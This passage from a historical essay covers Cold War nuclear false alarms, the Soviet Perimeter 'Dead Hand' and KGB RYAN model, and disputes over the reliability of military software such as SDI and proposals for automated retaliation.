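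It is unclear how long it took for doubts about the warning to prevail. NORAD officers told Senator Hart the following month that they had seen "a very high probability" of error almost from the outset, but they had an obvious reason to stress their early doubts. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Simulated data are also harder to dismiss than random data because someone has designed them to look like a real attack.

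Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, told the most famous story about that night. In his memoir, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, calls back to say 2,200, and calls a third time to cancel the alarm a minute before Brzezinski means to telephone the president. Kimball (2019) dates the same call to June 1980. The jump from about 200 missiles to more than 2,000 resembles what the screens showed that June, but the exercise tape in Gates's version was part of the November alarm. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined details from the two nights.

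The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Carter's officials replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting. He warned American officials that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the handling of them showed complacency.

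### The faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip costing 46 cents apparently began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was part of a multiplexer, the device that turned the computer's results into messages.

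The first sign was on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate. The fault returned on 3 June, at about 2.25 a.m. in Washington. The records disagree on details, and this timeline follows the reconstruction by Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces:

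| Minutes after first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | It orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | With the screen clear, crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | The screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
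| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The false data came from NORAD, the only command post that could not see them. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that NORAD's screen received its information by another route. NORAD also had no display of the messages it was sending.

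Hart and Goldwater reported that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The officers could check the sensor data because the satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent it directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers.

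The Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to a higher level ten minutes after the first conference began, which is odd if everyone was convinced there was no threat. The senators accepted that this was a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that too generous. He thinks the officers were following their checklists, which had no entry for nonsensical computer data, and that they felt unable to add one. His explanation fits the timeline better, because NORAD had already rejected the data twice and an aircraft took off as a result of the higher-level conference.

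On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning appeared again. Software that technicians had installed to catch the error did not work. Crews ran to their bombers again and started engines. The Pentagon closed its display conference after about two minutes, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists this as another threat assessment conference. That is probably a mistake, because the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alert, places the conference below that level.

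The chip was probably at fault, but this has not been proven. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests. A contractor's analysis still blamed it. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the 6 shown in the Pentagon on 6 June.

NORAD could make its repairs without identifying the chip. It switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software until engineers could check the main one. It changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added programs to compare each outgoing message with its input, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. The command posts opened permanent voice circuits to identify false displays. Strategic Air Command had previously told its duty officer to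 alert the crews on any indication of attack. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, he would now wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence or data directly from the sensors showed an attack.

The remedy for the fault behind the false alarm of November 1979 was a separate test centre, which cost $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

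### Petrov and the sunlit clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a bunker near Moscow received a satellite warning that an American missile had been launched from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Four more warnings followed. The officer in charge was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a software engineer who usually worked on the warning system's programs. Relations with the United States were bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

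The satellites, called Oko, had entered service in late 1982 before they were fully ready. They viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how this choice probably led to the false alarm. Close to the equinox, the Sun, the high clouds over Montana and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. As more clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. The paper calls this explanation a guess based on analysis. In the year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the same fields from a different angle, which would be the expected remedy if the explanation is right.

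Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He later said that a real American attack would have been massive, that he knew the system had flaws, and that he had a gut feeling. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but this can't have counted for much so early. The radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning of missiles that take about 30 minutes to arrive, so they would have detected nothing in the first five minutes of a real attack either.

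Accounts disagree on what Petrov did after judging the warning false. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, says he reported a false alarm to his superiors. The system sent its alerts to the General Staff automatically, so he could advise his superiors to disbelieve the warning but could not keep it from them.

In an interview in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Podvig said that the standard procedure, in Soviet as in Russian times, was to wait for nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. The popular story that Petrov saved the world also assumes that Soviet leaders would instead have launched on warning. If Podvig is right, the worst likely result that night was what Chatham House calls a preliminary command, which would have prepared the chain of command to pass on a launch order, and accidental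 war was much less likely than the story suggests. A preliminary command would still have been a dangerous step for a government that already expected the worst of the United States, and Petrov did not know how his superiors would react.

The public learned of the case only in the early 1990s, from Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. Petrov recalled that Votintsev praised him at first. Investigators then pressed Petrov about why he had not written down events as they happened. He believed they wanted a scapegoat, because rewarding him would have meant blaming the people who designed the system.

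### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket and took it for a possible missile. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from Norway to study the northern lights. General Anatoly Sokolov, quoted in the EurAsian Times' *“5 Minutes” To Nuclear Attack!*, said that civilian and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight. Later Russian press accounts compared the rocket's path to that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Russian planners worried that a single Trident exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before a larger attack.

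Norway had told Russia and more than 30 other countries about the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. It fell into the sea after 24 minutes.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's flight with his generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger at all. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the system activated automatically all the way up to the briefcase, but that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews.

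Podvig's opinion seems to have shifted. In PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, written ten years after the event, he thought the alarm had apparently gone to the top of the chain of command. By 2020 he considered it highly unlikely that it had reached Yeltsin, and found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the next day. Several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the missile forces.

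No official record of the day is public. Yeltsin's statement is the main evidence for the alarming version, and he made it when he had something to gain. Even if it was true, Russia was very unlikely to launch over one rocket, because its practice was to wait for explosions.

### Why a second sensor has to fail differently

In each of these cases, people had to decide how far to trust an alarm. How far they should trust it depends heavily on how rare real attacks are, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the days without one. Nobody has measured these rates, but a false alarm rate of 1 per cent is not absurd, since four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about 0.7 per cent of days.

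Over 10 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack about once in a thousand times, even though the sensor is "99 per cent accurate". Adding a second sensor with the same rates, and believing only alarms that both report, gives very different results depending on whether they share faults:

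| Arrangement | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 98 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

A second sensor's agreement with the first multiplies the odds of a real attack by *d*/*c*, where *d* is the chance that the second sensor detects a real attack and *c* is the chance that it repeats a false alarm from the first. If *d* is 0.99 and the sensors are independent, with *c* at 0.01, the odds rise by a factor of 99. If the sensors share half of their false alarms, *c* is 0.5 and the odds rise by a factor of about 2.

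Better sensors do not make up for shared false alarms. If engineers made both sensors ten times less prone to false alarms but half of those alarms were still shared, an alarm from both would be real about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for two mediocre but independent sensors. Dual phenomenology is an attempt to keep *c* small by choosing sensors that are fooled by different things.

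The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 bypassed this protection because they originated in the computers that handled the merged sensor data. On 3 June 1980 two command posts displayed incoming missiles, but one multiplexer had produced both displays, so the second provided almost no additional evidence of an attack. The fault was random and the numbers disagreed, which made it easier to spot than a fault that sent everyone the same plausible figures. The five launch warnings Petrov received likewise all came from one satellite facing the same sunlight.

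The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. In a crisis where the daily chance of attack has risen to 1 in 100, an alarm from the same single sensor would be right half the time. Officers would be correct to take it more seriously, and a false alarm would then be far more dangerous.

### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980 and that "the total system worked properly", because people had caught the computer error. They thought it prudent to have sent the crews to their bombers, since a bomber on the ground has only minutes to escape and many more decisions were required between starting the engines and launching an attack. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible act. But he also told him in private that the false alarms had weakened his confidence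 in the computers, that the situation was "very serious", and that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

The official view resembles what scholars call high-reliability theory. Its supporters studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if they put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. By contrast, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Safety devices can make matters worse, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

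The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided mostly with Perrow. He argued that the false warnings might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape than to admit faults in the system's design. The computer scientist Alan Borning wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that nobody can test such a system under the conditions of a real nuclear attack, so its programmers cannot know which situations they have failed to imagine.

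The false alarms of June 1980 support Perrow's point about safety devices fairly well. The message that carried the false attack was meant to test the lines, the software added after the first alarm failed to stop the second, and the search for the fault made it recur. The alarm of November 1979 fits less well, because NORAD had foreseen the danger of testing on live computers and had asked for the means to avoid it. GAO judged the failures of both years preventable and blamed faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages, which were largely matters of ordinary bad management and easier to correct than complexity.

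Tight coupling also only partly describes these cases. People had time to compare screens and telephone radar sites, and they could reverse the steps they took. But they would not have had much more time. The alert on 3 June lasted 33 minutes, longer than a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive. A president who wanted to launch the silo missiles before they were hit would have had to decide well before the official "no" at minute 29, relying on NORAD's earlier, less formal assurances.

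The safe outcome of all five false alarms is weaker evidence for the safeguards than it seems. If each alarm had carried a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a launch, there would still have been about a three in four chance that all five ended safely. The record rules out a system that usually fails, but even a small chance of failure is worrying when the result is nuclear war. The officers' reasons for doubting the warnings are better evidence for the safeguards, above all that they could check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computer.

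Hart and Goldwater's verdict was favourable, but they had noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were false. They asked, but did not settle, whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The repairs removed the known faults, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that false reports "have not stopped", and that the computers at NORAD and the other command posts still processed warning data differently.

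## Automated retaliation and machine assessment of war risk, 1979–1995

The computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could report an attack but not respond to one. In the same years Soviet engineers were building a system that could send an order to retaliate after the country's leaders had died. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, was developing a computer model to estimate when the United States might be tempted to strike. American officials were funding research into software that would help commanders run battles and might one day direct a defence against missiles. Several prominent computer scientists objected that nobody could make such software trustworthy.

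### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

A decapitation strike kills a country's leaders, or cuts them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union was especially vulnerable to one because so few people could give the order. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, put the number at three political leaders at most, and perhaps only the general secretary if time was very short. If they failed to act, the arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless".

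New radars and satellites had raised Soviet warning of American land-based missiles to about 30 minutes by 1983. But late that year NATO began to deploy the Pershing II missile in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that it would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning. The board pointed out that the missile could not reach Moscow from there. Its range was 1,800 kilometres, though Soviet-bloc sources put it at 2,500. The Soviet leaders' poor health was another weakness, since three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985.

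Work on a remedy had begun in the 1970s. The system was called Perimeter, and it became known in the West as the "Dead Hand". Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together its operation from interviews with Russians who had designed and run it, and checked key details with American officials:

1. In a crisis the General Staff sends a message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it switches the system on.
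2. Instruments check whether contact with the General Staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and sends it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Command rockets at those sites, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, record the order and take off.
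5. For about 30 minutes they fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order. The missiles below launch without any action by their own crews.

American intelligence observed a full rehearsal of Perimeter on 13 November 1984 but recognised only two missile tests, 40 minutes apart. The first missile, a command rocket fired from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, relayed the launch order to a large intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

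The United States, like the Soviet Union, had command rockets. From the 1960s until 1991 it kept a few Minuteman missiles fitted with transmitters that could broadcast a launch order to its forces. Perimeter was unusual because its equipment could put together an order when nobody in Moscow was answering.

### What the crew in the bunker did

In Blair's account, a small team in the bunker carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is "totally automated". The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) is the fullest history of the system, gives the crew a larger role. According to a passage reproduced in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the officers sat in deep concrete globes and waited for three conditions: advance permission from higher authority, seismic sensor readings that showed nuclear strikes, and the loss of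 all communications. They "could" then launch the command rockets.

The legend of a fully automatic Soviet retaliation system probably comes from a design that the Soviet military considered and rejected. John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon in the early 1990s and heard differing accounts. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, described a system that would fire by itself once someone had switched it on in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had proposed such a trigger but the General Staff had turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Podvig also believes the fully automatic version never got past the proposal stage.

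The accounts therefore agree that people had to switch the system on and that a crew sat in the bunker. They differ on whether the crew decided anything. An officer ordered to turn a key when three conditions are met could still refuse, but the crew's orders are not public. Refusing would also be hard, because the officer would have every reason to think Moscow had been destroyed.

Two men who worked on Perimeter, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, defended it as a restraint on their own side. They argued that leaders who knew retaliation would follow an attack could wait to see whether a warning was real, instead of launching immediately for fear that a strike would prevent any retaliation. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces Zheleznyakov's remark to Wired magazine that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". This argument answers the common objection that a secret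 doomsday device deters nobody, since the system could reassure Soviet leaders even if the Americans did not know about it.

The three conditions give less protection than three independent ones would, because one event could meet them all. Leaders would give permission in a severe crisis, which is also when a conventional attack on command posts near Moscow would be most likely. Such an attack could cut communications and shake the ground. The remaining safeguards would be the crew and the sensors' ability to distinguish conventional explosions from nuclear ones. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis. RAND analysts later listed a false indication from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war, alongside a false alarm and a conventional war that escalates.

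Russian officials still mention the system. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands the missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was functioning and had been "improved", without explaining how. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, mentioned the Dead Hand in July 2025 during a public quarrel with President Trump, who then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. These statements are good evidence that some version survives. But officials who want to frighten an opponent have no reason to correct myths about the system, so what they say is poor evidence of how it works.

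### The KGB's score for Soviet power

Unlike Perimeter, which was meant for use after an attack, the KGB's computer model was meant to warn of one months or years ahead. According to the board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in the late 1970s that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The Politburo approved the idea, and the model began running in 1979. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when the word for "surprise" came first.

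The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements. They reportedly represented the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it:

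| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board also recorded a claim, from a source whose identity is redacted, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But it found no link between the model and any military plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared for a score below 40.

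The weights are not public, but a simplified calculation shows how much the score depends on them. Suppose there are only two factors, and the Soviet Union has 90 per cent of American military strength and 30 per cent of American economic strength. If both count equally, the score is (90 + 30) / 2 = 60, which is safe. If the economy counts three times as much, the score is (90 + 3 × 30) / 4 = 45, close to the threshold. The difference comes entirely from the weights a specialist chose when building the model.

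A worse problem was that the model measured strength, while the danger depended on American intentions. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it became superior enough. Yet the Soviet Union had been far weaker than the United States in the early 1950s, and the United States had not attacked. A drop from 60 to 45 probably described a stagnating economy fairly, but it was weak evidence that war was approaching.

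The board suspected that the top Soviet leaders still found the number persuasive, because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They received reports based on the model once a month.

### Collection orders and alarming replies

RYAN was also the name of a worldwide search for signs of attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its senior officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB made warning of such a strike its top priority. In February 1983 it sent its London station a standing order to look for preparations for an attack and to report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new.

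Soviet analysts compiled a list of signs that eventually grew to 292. Officers were to note full car parks and late-night work at government buildings, stocks in blood banks, the movements of senior officials, the transfer of important documents to protected archives, and the mass slaughter of livestock. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, published files on the project from the Stasi, the East German security service, which helped the KGB compile the list. The files include reports up to April 1989.

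Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a vicious circle. Moscow demanded alarming information, officers who did not believe in the threat supplied it, and headquarters, alarmed by their reports, demanded more. The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle". Two officers in London complained that Moscow was mistaken, and suspected that their own station was partly to blame. A falling score would have added to the cycle by giving headquarters a reason to ask for signs of attack, which would then have made the score look more ominous. This could have happened even if the reports never entered the model, because the same few leaders could read both the reports and the score.

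A long list of warning signs produces false alarms even when everyone reports honestly. If each of 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing for innocent reasons in a given fortnight, about 15 would appear on average. An analyst might learn to ignore 15, but innocent signs also come in clusters. A military exercise can involve an airlift, protective suits and unusual radio traffic all at once, and so resemble preparation for war.

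### Able Archer and the historians' dispute

NATO held such an exercise, Able Archer 83, from 7 to 11 November 1983. Headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an imaginary war. The exercise came six weeks after Petrov's false alarm and shortly before the first Pershing missiles arrived. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response.

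American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. The board disagreed in 1990. It believed that some Soviet leaders had been truly afraid, and that Washington might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It also criticised analysts for defending the most likely explanation instead of asking how much harm would follow if a less likely one were true. The National Security Archive published the board's review in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015), after a 12-year campaign for its release.

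Not everyone accepted the board's reading. Robert McFarlane, who had been Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1988 that the president had regarded Gordievsky's reports as part of a wider Soviet "war-scare" campaign, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021). For *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles searched archives in former Warsaw Pact countries and found no sign that their leaders believed the exercise was cover for an attack or considered striking first. He traced the story of a near-war mostly to Gordievsky's recollections.

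Miles also doubts that RYAN could have driven anyone to war in 1983. A month before the exercise, a senior KGB officer told the Stasi that the central decisions about the project "have yet to be taken". The project belonged to a research institute, and specialists did not settle the list of signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, considered it a waste of time. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, noted that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for attacks, and saw no reason to expect better from Soviet ones.

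This seems hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since 1979. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer who commented on the Stasi files, also found no numerical weights in them, while the board described 40,000 weighted elements. The simplest explanation is that one name covered two tools, a model of national power and a checklist of warning signs that the KGB never managed to automate. The Stasi files mostly concern the checklist, so they neither confirm nor refute the board's account of the model, which still depends on intelligence sources that nobody outside the government can check.

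In July 1981, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was "not willing to start a war" and wanted enough superiority to win without one. The evidence therefore indicates that Soviet leaders had a real and growing fear of American superiority and took some military precautions. There is little evidence that they came close to attacking in November 1983, and no computer score is known to have played a part that week.

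### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research in the United States, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. Its managers planned to develop faster chips, computer vision, speech recognition and expert systems together, and to prove them in three military applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy.

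An expert system applies rules that programmers collect from human specialists, such as "if a ship's radar is broken, do not assign it to air defence". The naval system was supposed to interpret uncertain reports, predict what an enemy would do, propose courses of action and explain the reasons for them, but an admiral would still make the decision.

The program that reached Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii was more modest. It tracked the readiness of ships, and when one dropped out, it suggested replacements and worked out the effect on other plans much faster than staff previously had. A planning program from the same line of research helped schedule military transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91.

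Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in *Strategic Computing* (2002), attribute the disappointing results of DARPA's programme largely to a failure to connect its parts. Separate teams built chips, software and applications on different schedules, and the general-purpose machine intelligence that was supposed to join them never appeared. Expert systems worked in narrow fields where the rules were known, but became hard to maintain as they grew. New managers at DARPA cut the AI work in the late 1980s, and funding moved towards high-performance computing.

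Some computer scientists had expected trouble with the battle-management goal. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of discussions among researchers in Palo Alto, California, in 1981, published an assessment of the initiative in 1984. Its members argued that a rule-based system is least reliable in situations its makers did not foresee, and that such situations are common in war. One member, Brian Cantwell Smith, cited the Moon alarm of 1960 as an example of a program that ran correctly but relied on an incomplete model of the world.

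### Parnas, Eastport and the missile shield

The same doubts mattered more for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the programme President Reagan announced in March 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Its software would have to detect an attack, predict each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons, and check whether every shot had worked. People could do little to help because the battle would probably last less than two hours.

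David Parnas, a software engineer with eight years' experience of programs for military aircraft, joined the panel that was to advise on this software and resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he did not object to weapons work in general. He argued first that software is unlike most other engineered products, which engineers can test under a few conditions and trust in between. They can do this with a bridge, for example, because a slightly heavier load bends it only slightly more. They can't rely on such tests for software, because changing one digit in a program's input can make it follow a completely different sequence of instructions.

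Testing every path is impossible for all but the smallest programs. One with 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) combinations, which a computer checking a million a second would finish in 13 days. With 60 conditions, it would need more than 36,000 years. Parnas observed that programmers cope by trial and error, releasing software when the rate of new faults becomes tolerable and then repairing it in use. He recalled that programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter and that computer trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

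Nobody could stage a realistic mass missile attack to test the SDI program beforehand, and there would be no time to correct it during a real one. Its programmers would also have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. Parnas did not expect AI to help. He distrusted expert systems because their makers added a rule each time an old one failed, and he asked where anyone would find a human expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

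He also rejected mathematical proof as a solution, partly because the programs proved correct by 1985 were shorter than 500 lines. Engineers have since verified entire operating-system kernels, but his other objection has held up better. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a reliable specification of a Soviet attack.

The organisation in charge of SDI had meanwhile asked a panel from industry, government and universities, the Eastport Study Group, to work out a suitable computing design. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software was feasible if designers made it a priority from the start. The panel criticised contractors for assuming tight central control and proposed many battle groups of sensors and weapons that could each fight with little help from the others. Two groups might then waste shots on the same missile, but a fault in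 one would not disable the rest. Engineers could also test a single group thoroughly and infer how the whole defence would perform.

The inference works only if the groups fail independently. Parnas replied that they would have to share tracking data and would all face the same unknown decoys. Suppose that three layers of defence each stop 90 per cent of the warheads that reach them, and that 10,000 are launched. If the layers fail independently, one warhead in a thousand gets through, or ten in all. But if a shared assumption makes every layer mistake the same 5 per cent of the warheads for decoys, those 500 all get through, however well the layers stop the rest.

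An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) supports Parnas on this point. They had 27 programmers separately write the same small program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

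Much of the profession joined the argument. In October 1985 MIT hosted a debate between Parnas and members of the Eastport group, with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility as a sponsor. Herbert Lin concluded in Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for missile defence might be impossible. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) in the files of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, answered that the critics had identified real difficulties but were wrong to call them insurmountable. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would make the defence fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* dismissed this as one of several incorrect assertions by critics.

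The United States never built the full system, so no test settled the dispute. Parnas was judging Reagan's promise, which required near-certainty that almost no missiles would get through. Eastport's design was a sensible way to build a more modest defence that would stop many missiles and keep working despite its own faults. Parnas had the better argument about Reagan's promise, because decentralising the system did not provide the realistic test he said was missing.

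### A lawsuit against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, took the complaint about untested software to court in 1984, when he sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over the ability to launch nuclear missiles on warning. He argued that the time for a decision was so short that computers would in effect make it, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and the president command of the forces.

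The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether Johnson was right, because the judges regarded nuclear strategy as a matter for the elected branches of government. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1988. Johnson's claim was too strong as a description of the procedure, since officers had rejected the computers' false warnings in 1979 and 1980, but it described the president's position more convincingly. A president with a few minutes to decide cannot investigate how a warning came about and has to rely on other people's confidence in the machines.

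### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, instead saw the shortage of time as a reason to automate. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) they warned that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the forces, using responses chosen in advance. A president would still have set the policy, but not in response to the actual attack.

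Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea within weeks. He wanted AI in almost every other part of the armed forces, but not in nuclear command. Other critics pointed out that a machine would have no records of real nuclear attacks to learn from, and that an enemy might deceive its sensors.

Perimeter is a misleading model for the proposal. By all accounts it waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, and its designers defended it as a way to avoid launching on warning. A system that acted on detection would launch on warning. It would receive every false alarm that the sensors and software produced, with no officers to telephone the radar sites as they did in 1979. Engineers could program it to make the same check, but only for faults they had thought of, and NORAD's engineers had not expected a test message to turn into a report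 of an attack.

An American system that waited for explosions, as Perimeter does, would be much safer but would add little, because the United States has prepared for the loss of its leaders by authorising other people to retaliate. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders had advance permission to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding on American soil. Delegation increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake, but any of them could also notice evidence that the designers of an automatic system had left out.

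## Computer networks on the battlefield, 1988–2016

While specialists argued over missile shields and automatic retaliation, conventional forces were connecting their computers so that every ship, battery and headquarters could see the same picture of the battle. Three well-documented failures between 1988 and 2003 show how errors in that picture could still lead forces to fire by mistake.

### Data links and shared maps

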